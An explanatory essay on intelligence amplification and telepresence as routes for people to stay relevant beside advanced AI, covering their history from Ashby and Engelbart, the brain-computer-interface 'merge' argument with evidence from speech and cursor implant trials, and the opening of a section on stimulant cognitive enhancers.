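# Intelligence amplification and telepresence as ways to keep people relevant alongside advanced AI

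## What staying relevant means, and the two routes to it

Intelligence amplification is any method that makes a person better at solving problems, through either external tools or changes within the body. Telepresence means acting through a distant machine with enough sensory feedback to work as if one were there. Engineers and scientists proposed both in the decades after the Second World War, mostly for reasons that had little to do with competition from machines, such as solving hard scientific problems and working in radioactive places. AI systems now match people at many kinds of work, and some researchers and companies have taken up the two ideas again as ways for people to stay relevant, by increasing what they can do and where they can do it.

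### Three senses of relevance

People disagree about what staying "relevant" means. Economic relevance means someone pays for what you do. Intellectual relevance means you can follow what an AI system produces and check whether it is right. Political relevance means your decisions still change what happens. People who argue about enhancement tend to treat evidence for one kind of relevance as if it settled the question of another.

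Suppose a firm uses an AI system to design bridges and keeps a structural engineer on salary because the law requires a licensed engineer's signature. After some years, she can no longer reconstruct the calculations behind the designs, and she signs because the earlier bridges stood up. She has kept her economic relevance but lost her intellectual relevance. A retired colleague might understand every line of the design and earn nothing from it. The engineer's political relevance depends on neither her salary nor her understanding, but on whether the bridge would wait if she refused to sign or the firm would find someone else to sign.

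A proposal can therefore succeed by one measure and fail by another. An implant that let the engineer absorb a design faster would help her understand it but would not change her power to stop the bridge. A driver who operates an excavator from another country earns a wage but has no more say than before over what the firm digs. Relevance in the economic and intellectual senses also depends on how a person compares with the software, so someone who improves by a tenth while the software doubles in ability becomes less relevant.

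### Amplifying intelligence, from Ashby to Vinge

The phrase "intelligence amplifier" goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who studied the theory of self-regulating machines. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argued that it was no use waiting for a genius to solve the problems of a complicated society. Intelligence tests had found few people with IQs above 150 and none above 200. He compared looking for a greater mind to a Roman engineer's hope of breeding stronger slaves. Engines eventually multiplied physical power, allowing a workman whose muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower to direct a thousand. Ashby wrote that an amplifier with the same ratio for thought would give its user an IQ of a million.

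Ashby's design treats solving a problem as selecting, from all possible answers, one that works. Producing candidates is easy. A trigonometric equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from 50 possible signs, is one of roughly 2^73 strings, yet Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code, produce it more than 100,000 times a second. The hard part is rejecting everything else, so his amplifier couples a source of random variation to a device that rejects candidates until one meets the designer's condition. The amplification comes from selecting in two stages, with a small selection setting off a much larger one. For example, a man chooses between two plumbers, and his secretary then picks the chosen plumber's number out of a directory of 50,000.

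Ashby's homeostat was a working machine built on this principle. It tried random combinations from a stock of about 300,000 until its four needles came to rest at their central positions. Ashby had not foreseen which combinations would work. His larger example was a machine for social policy. People would specify the outcome, for instance fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and the machine would search for an organisation of society that stayed within those limits. Most readers would now call such a device an AI system. Its users would keep a kind of political relevance because they choose the goal, but they would not need to understand the solution.

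J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted people to be more involved in the process. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he began with a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He had spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements to a common form. He knew that one person was an inadequate sample, but the record suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare situations that no program covers, while computers would do the routine work between decisions.

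Licklider was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to machines alone, but he expected a "fairly long interim" of symbiosis before that. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. He reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

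Licklider also described a less attractive arrangement, already visible in large control systems. Designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, so the human operators mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate. He did not count this as symbiosis. A successful human-AI team today may likewise include a person only because engineers have not yet automated the remaining work, so its success does not prove that people matter.

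The fullest early statement of the tool-based route came from Douglas Engelbart at the Stanford Research Institute, in an October 1962 report to the US Air Force. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions. Engelbart credited Ashby with the term "intelligence amplification" but hesitated before accepting it, because he did not intend to raise anyone's native intelligence. He wanted to improve the combination of a trained person and that person's language, methods and equipment. On his account, the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole combination, so a person who lost the tools would be no cleverer than before.

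Engelbart's example was an architect at a computer screen. The architect cuts an excavation into a hillside site, tries out walls and floors, views the design from different angles, and learns that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The computer calculates and draws, but the architect works through the design as it develops and so keeps control of the reasoning. Engelbart gave no end date for this partnership. He did note that a person affects the world only through what he can transmit by "limited motor channels", a constraint that supporters of brain interfaces have since made central.

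Three decades later, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed intimate human-computer interfaces and biological improvement of the intellect beside AI as ways to produce minds greater than human (*The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993). He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than creating AI, because it builds on a mind that already works. Some of his proposals needed no surgery, such as tournaments for teams of chess players and computers, while others did. He wrote that a link of 100 bits per second into the brain would already help stroke patients, and that tapping the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second. But a high-bandwidth channel in addition to the brain's existing pathways looked vastly harder, and he speculated that the electrodes might have to be in place while an embryo's brain was forming.

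Vinge had hoped that amplification would turn out to be the safer route, but he ended unsure. One reader of his draft warned of "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge worried that enhanced humans would retain an evolved taste for deadly competition. He also expected automation to spread to higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller fraction of humanity. Better tools for those few would not by themselves enable more people to do such work.

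### Acting at a distance

In *Telepresence* (1980), Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, asked readers of *Omni* magazine that June to imagine a jacket lined with sensors and small motors. Each movement of the wearer's arm and fingers drives mechanical hands in another city or on another planet, and the wearer sees and feels what those hands meet. Minsky took the word "telepresence" from his friend Patrick Gunkel because it emphasised the quality of the feedback.

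Teleoperation, the remote control of a machine by a person with or without that feeling, already existed. Argonne National Laboratory had made crude mechanical hands around 1947 for handling dangerous chemicals, and in 1954 its scientist Ray Goertz used electric motors to let the operator feel some of the contact force. Minsky thought the arms then in use at nuclear plants were little better than pliers. He wanted a five-fingered hand that moved like a human one, and guessed that a proper programme might take ten to 20 years and cost $1 billion. Susumu Tachi of the University of Tokyo had a similar idea, "telexistence", in the same year. It differs from plain teleoperation in giving the operator the sense of being in the distant place, according to *The Japanese professor who's spent three decades perfecting a human avatar*, a profile from ISPR, a society for research on presence.

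Minsky's economic argument for telepresence was that people could sell manual skills abroad without travelling. A labourer in Botswana or India could work in Japan or Antarctica, and a freer market for skills would make each worker less dependent on one employer. He also expected many operators to hand their tasks to robots and become supervisors. This is now called supervisory control, in which the machine does the routine steps and the person sets goals and steps in when it fails. In the long run, he expected computers to run the same sensors and hands, because each step toward telepresence is also a step toward robots. This is awkward for a route meant to keep people relevant, since the equipment that lets a distant person do a job is much of what a robot would need to do it alone.

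### Neurons, bits and standard deviations

Neurons, or nerve cells, signal to other cells with spikes, which are electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode is a conductor that picks up these voltages or passes current to stimulate the cells around it. A fine electrode inside the brain can record spikes from single neurons, whereas one on the scalp picks up only the blurred sum of signals from very many. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Its decoder is the trained model that turns the recordings into movements, words or commands.

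Engineers measure the traffic in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, and a choice among N such options carries log2 N bits. In Ashby's example, choosing the plumber took one bit and finding his number took 15.6, since 2^15.6 is about 50,000. An information rate is the number of bits a person or device conveys each second, after allowing for errors. Someone who picks correctly among 32 equally likely keys twice a second conveys 10 bits per second, and fewer if some presses are wrong.

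Studies of drugs, brain stimulation and genes report results in a different unit, the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread in a population. IQ scales set the average at 100 and the SD at 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of people score above 115, a little over 2 per cent above 130, and one in 740 above 145. The curve predicts that only one person in 76 billion would score above 200, so the empty right-hand side of Ashby's chart partly reflects the way testers build the scale. His IQ of a million was a figure of speech, because an IQ expresses how rare a performance is and can't be multiplied like horsepower. Strong amplification means a gain of several SDs in general problem-solving ability, which would put a person above almost everyone now alive.

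An effect size is the average of the treated group minus the average of the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation. An effect size of 0.2 on an IQ test would be three points, enough to lift the average treated person above about 58 per cent of untreated people. The choice of test matters because a gain of 0.2 in remembering word lists need not carry over to reasoning, let alone to a job.

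### AI capability in late 2026

AI models have improved quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates them, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put it at at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and considers its present tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent on a corrected set in September 2026, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive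 environments, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave that model 62.7 per cent with its standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used features of OpenAI's design. Models seem less consistent at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set agents to work on unpublished questions from two research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' own authors rejected both results. All of these tests involve work at a computer, so they are little evidence of how well machines can do manual work.

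### The positions and what divides them

Supporters of brain-computer interfaces believe that people think faster than they can speak or type, so a direct link would let them keep up with AI. Others, who expect smaller gains sooner, favour brain stimulation and cognitive enhancers, which are drugs that healthy people take to improve attention, memory or reasoning. Advocates of strong amplification consider these gains too small to matter against AI and want much deeper biological change. Supporters of telepresence leave the brain as it is and try to widen the market for human manual work and judgement. Some sceptics doubt that the devices or drugs will work, while others accept that they may but expect AI to make even enhanced people unnecessary.

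These people disagree on four questions. The first is whether communication speed is the limit, since a faster channel out of the brain would achieve little if thinking is the slow part. The second is whether a person still adds anything to a capable AI. Licklider could assume that people would frame the problems and judge the answers, but that is no longer safe to assume. The third is who will pay for human operators once a learned policy (a model that controls a robot by itself after training, often on recordings of those same operators) can do the work. The fourth is whether enhancement can arrive in time, which is the biggest problem for the most ambitious proposals. A change made in an embryo takes about twenty years to produce an adult who can use it, and AI systems will also have those years to improve.

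## The case for connecting brains directly to computers

Surgeons implant brain-computer interfaces in people who have lost the use of their limbs or voice. The proposal to give healthy people similar devices comes largely from the founders of technology companies. Their argument starts from Engelbart's 1962 observation that people affect the world only through slow muscle movements. They worry that AI systems don't have this constraint.

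### The merge argument

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 and has argued ever since that people will fall behind AI because their link to machines is slow. A fast computer connection can carry more in a second than a person could type in a lifetime. Musk worries more about how slowly people get their intentions out than about how they take information in, since the eyes take in a great deal at once. At Neuralink's launch in July 2019 he said that people would be left behind even if AI turned out to be benign, and that a fast enough interface would give them the option of going along with it. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman he compared an AI system waiting for human words to someone talking to a tree. In a post of 30 October 2026, which El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reproduced, he wrote that output bandwidth "will vastly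 exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years".

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was more worried about conflict when he wrote a blog post called "The Merge" in 2017. He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant can't both succeed, so the best outcome was probably for people and machines to become one team. He thought the process had already begun, because phones were directing what people did and search engines were determining what they thought. The merge might take the form of electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. The phrase is still in use, and *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of Neuralink's first patient, uses it for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

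Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, a research company that develops brain interfaces, in a personal capacity. OpenAI, which he heads, joined its first funding round in January 2026, putting him on both sides of the investment. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) makes a milder argument than either man's. It argues that computing has become more useful each time people gained a more direct way to express intent, and that a brain interface would be a natural next step for working with AI. OpenAI also expects AI to speed up the research and to work out what a user wants from weak and noisy signals. The announcement doesn't mention people falling behind or machines becoming rivals, and much of its argument would apply equally to other improvements in input devices, such as a better keyboard.

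Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, makes the most ambitious version of this case. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects that in the 2030s microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect remote computers to the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of our reasoning. The added computing would work as extra neocortex rather than as a separate machine, and the thoughts it produced would feel like the person's own.

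These versions share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will exceed unaided people at most kinds of thinking, and nobody will halt their development.
2. People who stay separate from those systems will lose influence over what happens, or come into conflict with them.
3. A person joined closely enough to an AI system would share in its abilities and keep a say in its aims.
4. What keeps the two apart is mainly the slow channel between brain and machine, above all the outgoing one.
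5. Engineers can build a much faster channel that healthy people could safely use, and can do so soon enough to matter.

People who want to stay relevant should therefore connect their brains to AI.

Musk depends heavily on the claim about the slow channel. Altman could drop it, since in his view people can merge with a chatbot through an ordinary screen. All of them need the claim that a closer link gives a person some say in what the AI does, but they defend it least. A faster connection between a person and an AI does not determine which of them decides. Experiments with implants can't resolve that question, though they are relevant to the fifth claim, about what engineers can build.

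### From a neuron to a spoken word

Most current implants read activity in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls voluntary movement. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) kills the nerve cells that drive the muscles and can leave a person unable to speak. But when that person tries to speak, the motor cortex still produces recognisable patterns of activity, which an implant can detect.

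The most fully documented speech implant belongs to a man with ALS in California. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a surgeon at the University of California, Davis, placed four small silicon arrays in the speech area of the man's left motor cortex in the summer of 2023. Each array has 64 electrodes on needles 1.5 millimetres long. Wires run under the scalp to titanium sockets on the skull, where a carer plugs in cables.

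Neuralink's N1 implant eliminates the sockets. It is a round case the size of a ten-pence coin, with 128 flexible threads that carry eight electrodes each, 1,024 in total, according to UCLH (2025), a London hospital group taking part in the company's British trial. A surgeon removes a disc of skull, and a robot sews the threads into the cortex.

The voltage at an electrode is mostly noise, so the next step is to find the spikes. The Davis equipment measures each electrode 30,000 times a second and keeps only the frequencies between 250 and 5,000 cycles a second, where spikes show up. Software counts a spike whenever the voltage falls below minus 4.5 times its root mean square, a measure of its usual size. Noise that followed a bell curve would cross that line about once in ten seconds. After 19 months, more than 90 per cent of the man's electrodes still registered at least two crossings a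 second. The software also measures the total power in the same band, which includes activity from cells too far away to produce a distinct spike.

Counting spikes reduces the data by a factor of at least 150. The man's 256 electrodes produce 7.7 million voltage measurements a second, while two summary figures per electrode, updated every 10 to 20 milliseconds, come to at most about 51,000 numbers a second. The Davis system can carry the full stream because it uses a cable, along with four computers on a trolley. A wireless implant with a small battery has to find the spikes on its own chip and transmit a summary. Neuralink published a design for such a chip in 2021, with 1,024 channels and built-in spike detection.

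Nobody knows in advance how a given electrode will respond when the person tries to move their tongue, so the decoder has to learn this from examples. The participant attempts to say sentences that appear on a screen, and training adjusts a neural network until its output matches the sounds of those sentences. In the Davis team's earlier report on the same man, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, the decoder got 99.6 per cent of words right from a vocabulary of 50 after only 30 minutes of attempted speech. The next day, with a further 1.4 hours of data and a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got 90.2 per cent. According to the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026), Neuralink's engineers trained a decoder for Kenneth Shock, an American with ALS, by having him speak sentences aloud, then mouth them,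 and finally imagine saying them without moving.

Every 80 milliseconds, the Davis decoder estimates the probability that the man is trying to produce each English phoneme, a unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another. These estimates are often ambiguous. For example, the lips move the same way for "b" and "p". A language model therefore searches for the sequence of words that best fits both the estimated sounds and the patterns of written English. If the signal could be either "bark" or "park", the model chooses "park" after "we walked the dog in the". The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on the man's own can read them out at the end of the sentence.

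The language model makes the output more accurate, but it also makes the remaining mistakes harder to spot because they come out as fluent English. The man rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct", and a listener would have to guess which words he meant.

*Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026), a Russian news report on Shock's implant, notes that the device needs a deliberate attempt to say a word or an imagined movement, and does not pick up passing thoughts or memories. This matters for Musk's promise because a decoder of attempted speech can hardly run faster than the person attempts to speak. It bypasses the paralysed muscles but still depends on the brain's system for moving them. In 2025 researchers decoded inner speech (words a person thinks without trying to say them) in real time, but the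 accuracy was unstable.

### Two million words at home

Speech implants had mostly worked with a research team in the room, and the man in the Davis study at first needed a research assistant to set up his system. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) names him as Casey Harrell. On day 281 after the operation, a change in the trial's terms allowed his carers to do the setup, which took about 20 minutes. He used the system on 364 of the next 397 days, and his average daily use rose from 3.7 hours to 9.5.

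Card and colleagues counted 3,801 hours of personal use over nearly two years, including the earlier supervised sessions. Using the implant, Harrell kept a full-time job and produced 1,960,163 words in 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. At that speed, the words took fewer than 600 hours. The remaining time includes correcting text, moving a cursor and leaving the system on in case he wanted to talk. Before the implant, he managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through people trained to interpret his speech.

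The quoted accuracy figure, 99.2 per cent of words, comes from a task in which Harrell repeated sentences from a screen. In his own conversations, 53.3 per cent of sentences came out exactly right. He corrected another 12.9 per cent using his gaze or the cursor, and rated 26.1 per cent mostly correct. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so if errors fell at random, about 94 per cent of words would have been right. This estimate is rough because errors probably cluster. Harrell also marked strictly, counting a missing plural as a mistake, and he produced most of the sentences before the team installed its best decoder.

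Harrell gradually switched from trying to make sounds to mouthing his words silently, which he found less tiring. In tests with prompted sentences, he spoke at 30.6 words a minute with more than 99 per cent accuracy when he used his voice, and at 49.7 words a minute with 96.5 per cent accuracy when he mouthed the words.

The same electrodes let him move a cursor by imagining movements of his hand. He selected targets on a grid of small squares at 2.9 bits per second, compared with 0.8 using a camera that tracked his eyes and required no surgery. With larger squares, the camera was faster, at 2.59 bits per second compared with 1.67 for the implant. He continued to use his eyes for most of the system's own menus.

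This is the strongest evidence for a brain interface in daily use, and it comes from one participant. Card and colleagues don't know how well the results would apply to other people or conditions. The wires pass through the skin, the computers are too bulky to take out of the house, and the team did not measure fatigue systematically.

### Neuralink's cursor and speech trials

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. Some of the threads then slipped out of his brain, and he temporarily lost some control of the cursor. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update*, from later that year, reports that he recovered and more than doubled the previous record for controlling a cursor with a brain interface. For the next patient, the surgeons reduced brain movement during the operation and the gap beneath the implant, and the company saw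 no threads retract. Even so, only about 400 of that patient's 1,024 electrodes gave useful signals, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Arbaugh set his record with an even smaller share, which Musk put at 10 to 15 per cent.

Cursor speeds have risen since then. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays Neuralink's claim that several participants have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people manage with a mouse, one of them in his first week. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second. Its engineers had first trained the decoder on 50,000 hours of unlabeled brain recordings, and they say such decoders kept working for weeks without recalibration. No other result for an implant comes so close to beating a healthy person. But Neuralink is comparing its best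 participant with an ordinary mouse user, who can also type and speak.

Participants can also type by imagining finger movements, and Neuralink reports a speed of 40 words a minute. Two people in a study by BrainGate, the academic consortium behind the Davis trial, typed up to 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

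In October 2026, Neuralink announced a more impressive result from its speech study, VOICE. It said a participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in his or her first week, with a 125,000-word vocabulary and an error rate of 5.8 per cent, or about one word in 17. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) notes that the result comes from one participant. Neuralink has not described the task or shown whether the performance lasts. The company plans to enrol about six people and will mainly measure harm from the device or surgery over 12 months, with speech as a secondary outcome. An investigator presented the early data at a meeting of ALS researchers, and Neuralink lists the presentation under the journal *Muscle & Nerve*, but it had not published a full peer-reviewed paper by the end of October.

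We can't rank the two systems without knowing which task Neuralink's participant was doing. If it was repeating prompted sentences, the participant was about 50% faster than Harrell was when mouthing silently, but made more errors. If it was free conversation, the result is considerably better than Harrell's. Neuralink has a clear advantage in hardware because its implant is wireless and leaves nothing sticking out of the scalp.

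During a 72-hour visit to one VOICE participant's home, engineers connected his implant to Grok, the AI model from Musk's AI company. El Español reports that he can silently say "hey Neuralink" and give an agent a task to carry out on his computer. The system recognises when he is trying to speak, so he no longer has to press a button. He also phoned his wife using a synthetic voice. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that these features are prototypes tested with one person, and that Neuralink has published nothing on their accuracy or reliability.

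Although the prototype connects a brain to an AI agent, which sounds like the merge that Musk describes, it carries only ordinary instructions that anyone else could give aloud. This is valuable for a man who can't speak, but a person who can would gain little beyond privacy.

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a company uses to support its request to sell a device. LINK will test how well people with ALS can control digital devices in daily life and how the implant holds up over time, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The announcement didn't include the trial's number of participants or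 end date. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the FDA approved the trial, not the implant. Neuralink says it has had "30+ participants" so far.

### Writing to the senses

The implants above only read brain activity. Writing to the brain is difficult because a stimulating current excites everything near the electrode at once, while natural sensation involves thousands of cells firing in a particular order. The resulting sensations are crude, such as a tingle or pressure in a finger, or a spot of light.

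Even a crude sensation of touch can be useful. *A Brain-Computer Interface That Evokes Tactile Sensations Improves Robotic Arm Control* (Flesher and colleagues, 2021) describes a paralysed man who steered a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. When the robotic hand touched something, the researchers stimulated the part of his brain that handles touch, and he felt it in his own hand. With this feedback, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2, mostly because he spent less time trying to grip it.

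Vision is harder because a useful image needs many points. *Visual Percepts Evoked with an Intracortical 96-Channel Microelectrode Array* (Fernández et al., 2021) describes a blind woman who had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. She saw spots of light and could recognise some letters. Neuralink is developing a visual implant called Blindsight, which received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation in September 2024. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but is weak evidence that a device works.

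For someone with healthy eyes, a screen delivers far more information than any such implant could. This limit is a problem for Kurzweil's proposal but not for Musk's, because Musk thinks the bottleneck is output from the brain. Kurzweil's extra neocortex in a computer would have to send its results back into the brain in a form that the person experiences as thought, which is far beyond writing single letters as dots of light.

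### Other ways to reach the brain

Electrodes inside the cortex give the clearest signals and require the most invasive surgery. Several companies are trying to get by with less.

Synchron, an American company, implants its device through the blood vessels. As Fortune (2023) describes it, a surgeon makes an incision at the base of the neck and manoeuvres the device up to the brain without opening the skull. The device, a mesh tube carrying electrodes, stays inside a vein beside the motor cortex. It records neurons only through the wall of the vein, and the vein limits how many electrodes fit. According to РБК-Україна's *Прорив від Neuralink*, users are mostly restricted to simple choices and clicks. Synchron has to get much more information from that position without causing clots, and a device that has grown into a vein is difficult to remove or upgrade.

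Surface arrays, such as Precision Neuroscience's thin film of electrodes, lie on the brain without piercing it. Each electrode records the combined activity of many neurons, but this signal can be stable. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, a man with ALS operated computer programs with six spoken commands, and the decoder recognised them with a median accuracy of about 91 per cent for three months without retraining. Surface arrays can also be fast. In *A High-Performance Neuroprosthesis for Speech Decoding and Avatar Control*, Metzger and colleagues (2023) decoded a paralysed woman's attempted speech at a median of 78 words a minute, slightly above Neuralink's figure three years later. However, the decoder got about one word in four wrong, with a vocabulary of roughly a thousand words. Developers of surface arrays have to reduce that error rate, and they still have to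 get the arrays through the skull.

Bridge Neurotech is pursuing ultrasound imaging of blood flow. Active neurons draw extra blood, and ultrasound can map this change in fine detail across a wide area of the brain. The blood responds a second or more after the neurons do. That delay matters little for detecting a decision, but it is a serious problem for following speech, because people can say several words in a second. Bone also weakens and distorts the sound. In *Decoding Motor Plans Using a Closed-Loop Ultrasonic Brain-Machine Interface*, Griggs and colleagues (2023) distinguished up to eight intended directions of movement in monkeys, but they had to open the animals' skulls.

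Merge Labs wants to change the signal that scanners detect. OpenAI says only that Merge Labs will combine biology, devices and AI to reach much higher bandwidth. One of its founders, Sumner Norman, worked on the ultrasound experiments in monkeys. Another, Mikhail Shapiro, is known for molecular reporters, which are molecules that alter how a cell looks to an ultrasound scanner. If neurons carried a reporter that responded when they fired, a scanner could detect their activity directly, without the delay before blood flow changes. Merge Labs would need to get such molecules into enough neurons, probably by gene therapy, and make them respond within thousandths of a second. It would also need to show that they do no harm over many years in a healthy brain.

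Wearable devices avoid surgery. Conduit, a start-up, is training models to turn recordings from a headset into text. The skull blurs the brain's electrical signals, and the face and jaw muscles produce stronger ones, so a decoder may learn to pick up tiny mouth movements and then fail when the person keeps still. A language model will also write a plausible sentence from a weak signal, so researchers need to check that the text depends on the brain recording by feeding the system random noise and comparing the results. A headset that passed such tests would suit healthy people much better than an implant, even if it were slower.

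### What healthy people would need

Every result so far restores or partly replaces a function the person had lost. Neuralink's speech study accepts only adults with severe and irreversible speech impairment who also have limited use of their arms, according to TrialX's *VOICE*. Harrell improved greatly, from six or seven words a minute to 56. But Neuralink puts conversational speed at 140 words a minute, so a healthy speaker who switched to either speech implant would slow down by about half or more. Neuralink describes its mission as restoring autonomy to people with medical needs "today" and unlocking human potential "tomorrow".

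Getting from the first goal to the second would take more channels, probably in more parts of the brain. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims over 200 bits per second for the company's implant, more than 20 times the early results from Neuralink's. Paradromics used its own benchmark and ran it on sheep, decoding which tones the animals were hearing. The result shows that the implant records well, but not that a person could send intentions out at that rate, because the information came in through the ears. Paradromics received permission for its first long-term human study in November 2025, and University of Michigan Health has since implanted the first participant. A January 2026 preprint from Neuralink offers some indirect encouragement. Estimates of how many independent patterns the motor cortex produces kept rising with the number of neurons recorded, so extra electrodes may keep finding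 new patterns, though people may not be able to learn to control them at will.

The implant would also have to last for decades. Harrell's electrodes have given good signals for nearly two years. A Dutch woman with ALS used a surface implant for much longer. She received it in 2015, and for more than three years it was her only way to communicate. According to Impact Lab's *Breakthrough in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), she used it less after six years and stopped in 2023. The researchers found no technical fault, and scans showed that her brain was shrinking, so the disease was the likely cause. If an implant lasted only seven years, a healthy 25-year-old could expect several replacement operations. Computer hardware becomes outdated even sooner, so anyone hoping to keep pace with AI might want an upgrade long before the implant wore out.

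Each electrode that enters the brain damages some tissue. It can tear small blood vessels, and scar tissue may then form around it and separate it from the neurons it is meant to record. Flexible threads irritate the brain less than stiff needles do when it moves, but they can work loose, as happened with Arbaugh. In June 2026, for the first time in its trials, Neuralink inserted threads through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, without cutting it open. That should make the operation gentler, though the threads still go into the cortex.

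Heat limits how many channels an implant can have. Amplifying, processing and transmitting the signals warms the surrounding tissue, and engineers generally try to keep the rise to about one degree Celsius. An implant with ten times as many channels would therefore have to use about a tenth of the power per channel, unless it were larger or sat further from the brain.

Surgical risk may be the hardest of these to accept. The FDA rejected Neuralink's first application for human trials in 2022 over safety concerns. In January 2026 the company, which then had 21 participants, said it had had no serious device-related adverse events, according to a Reuters report carried by Radio USA. Finding no events among 21 people is compatible with a true rate as high as 13 per cent, and "device-related" may leave out complications of the operation itself. Someone who can't move or speak might reasonably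 accept a risk that high. A healthy person would be risking a stroke or brain infection for a device that is currently a slower way to communicate than talking. The LINK trial will improve the estimate of risk, but only for people with ALS, who have far more to gain.

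## The case for drugs and brain stimulation

Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day, and methylphenidate and amphetamine mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Healthy people also take these stimulants as cognitive enhancers. Supporters think the drugs suit healthy adults far better than a brain implant, because a pill works within hours, requires no surgery and wears off within a day or so.

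In December 2008 Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, and six colleagues argued in *Nature* that mentally competent adults should be free to take such drugs. They put the drugs in the same moral category as schooling, sleep and computers. They also wanted better evidence on the drugs' benefits and risks, and rules to stop employers and schools from pressuring people to take them. The following year Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, both then at Oxford, argued that even small gains could matter a great deal across a whole society. A drug that raised output by 1 per cent would be hard to notice in one worker, but a million workers taking it would add as much output as 10,000 new workers.

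The effect is proportionally larger at the top of the scale. If a drug raised everyone's general ability by just 0.12 SD, the share of people with IQs above 145 would rise by nearly half, from one in 740 to about one in 500. This assumes that the drug works as well on the cleverest people as on everyone else, and that it improves general ability rather than alertness. Most of the research on stimulants bears on one of these assumptions.

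Many people already take these drugs without waiting for the results of research. *Beyond attention*, a 2026 paper on methylphenidate, cites a global survey in which 14 per cent of the general population said they had taken drugs of this kind in the past year to think better, up from 5 per cent in 2015.

### How stimulants act

Neurons communicate by releasing chemicals into the narrow gap between cells, and transporter proteins then pump them back. The two chemicals that matter most here are dopamine, which has a large part in motivation and reward, and noradrenaline, which promotes alertness. Methylphenidate blocks the dopamine transporter and, more weakly, the noradrenaline transporter, so both chemicals stay in the gap for longer. Amphetamine does the same and also makes cells release extra dopamine. How modafinil works is less clear. It interferes with both transporters, as Bowman, Coghill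 and colleagues (2023) explain in *Not so smart?*, but it also changes the levels of two other signalling chemicals, glutamate and GABA.

Adenosine builds up in the brain during waking hours and makes people sleepy by attaching to receptors on their neurons. Caffeine occupies those receptors without activating them, so people feel less tired even though the adenosine is still there.

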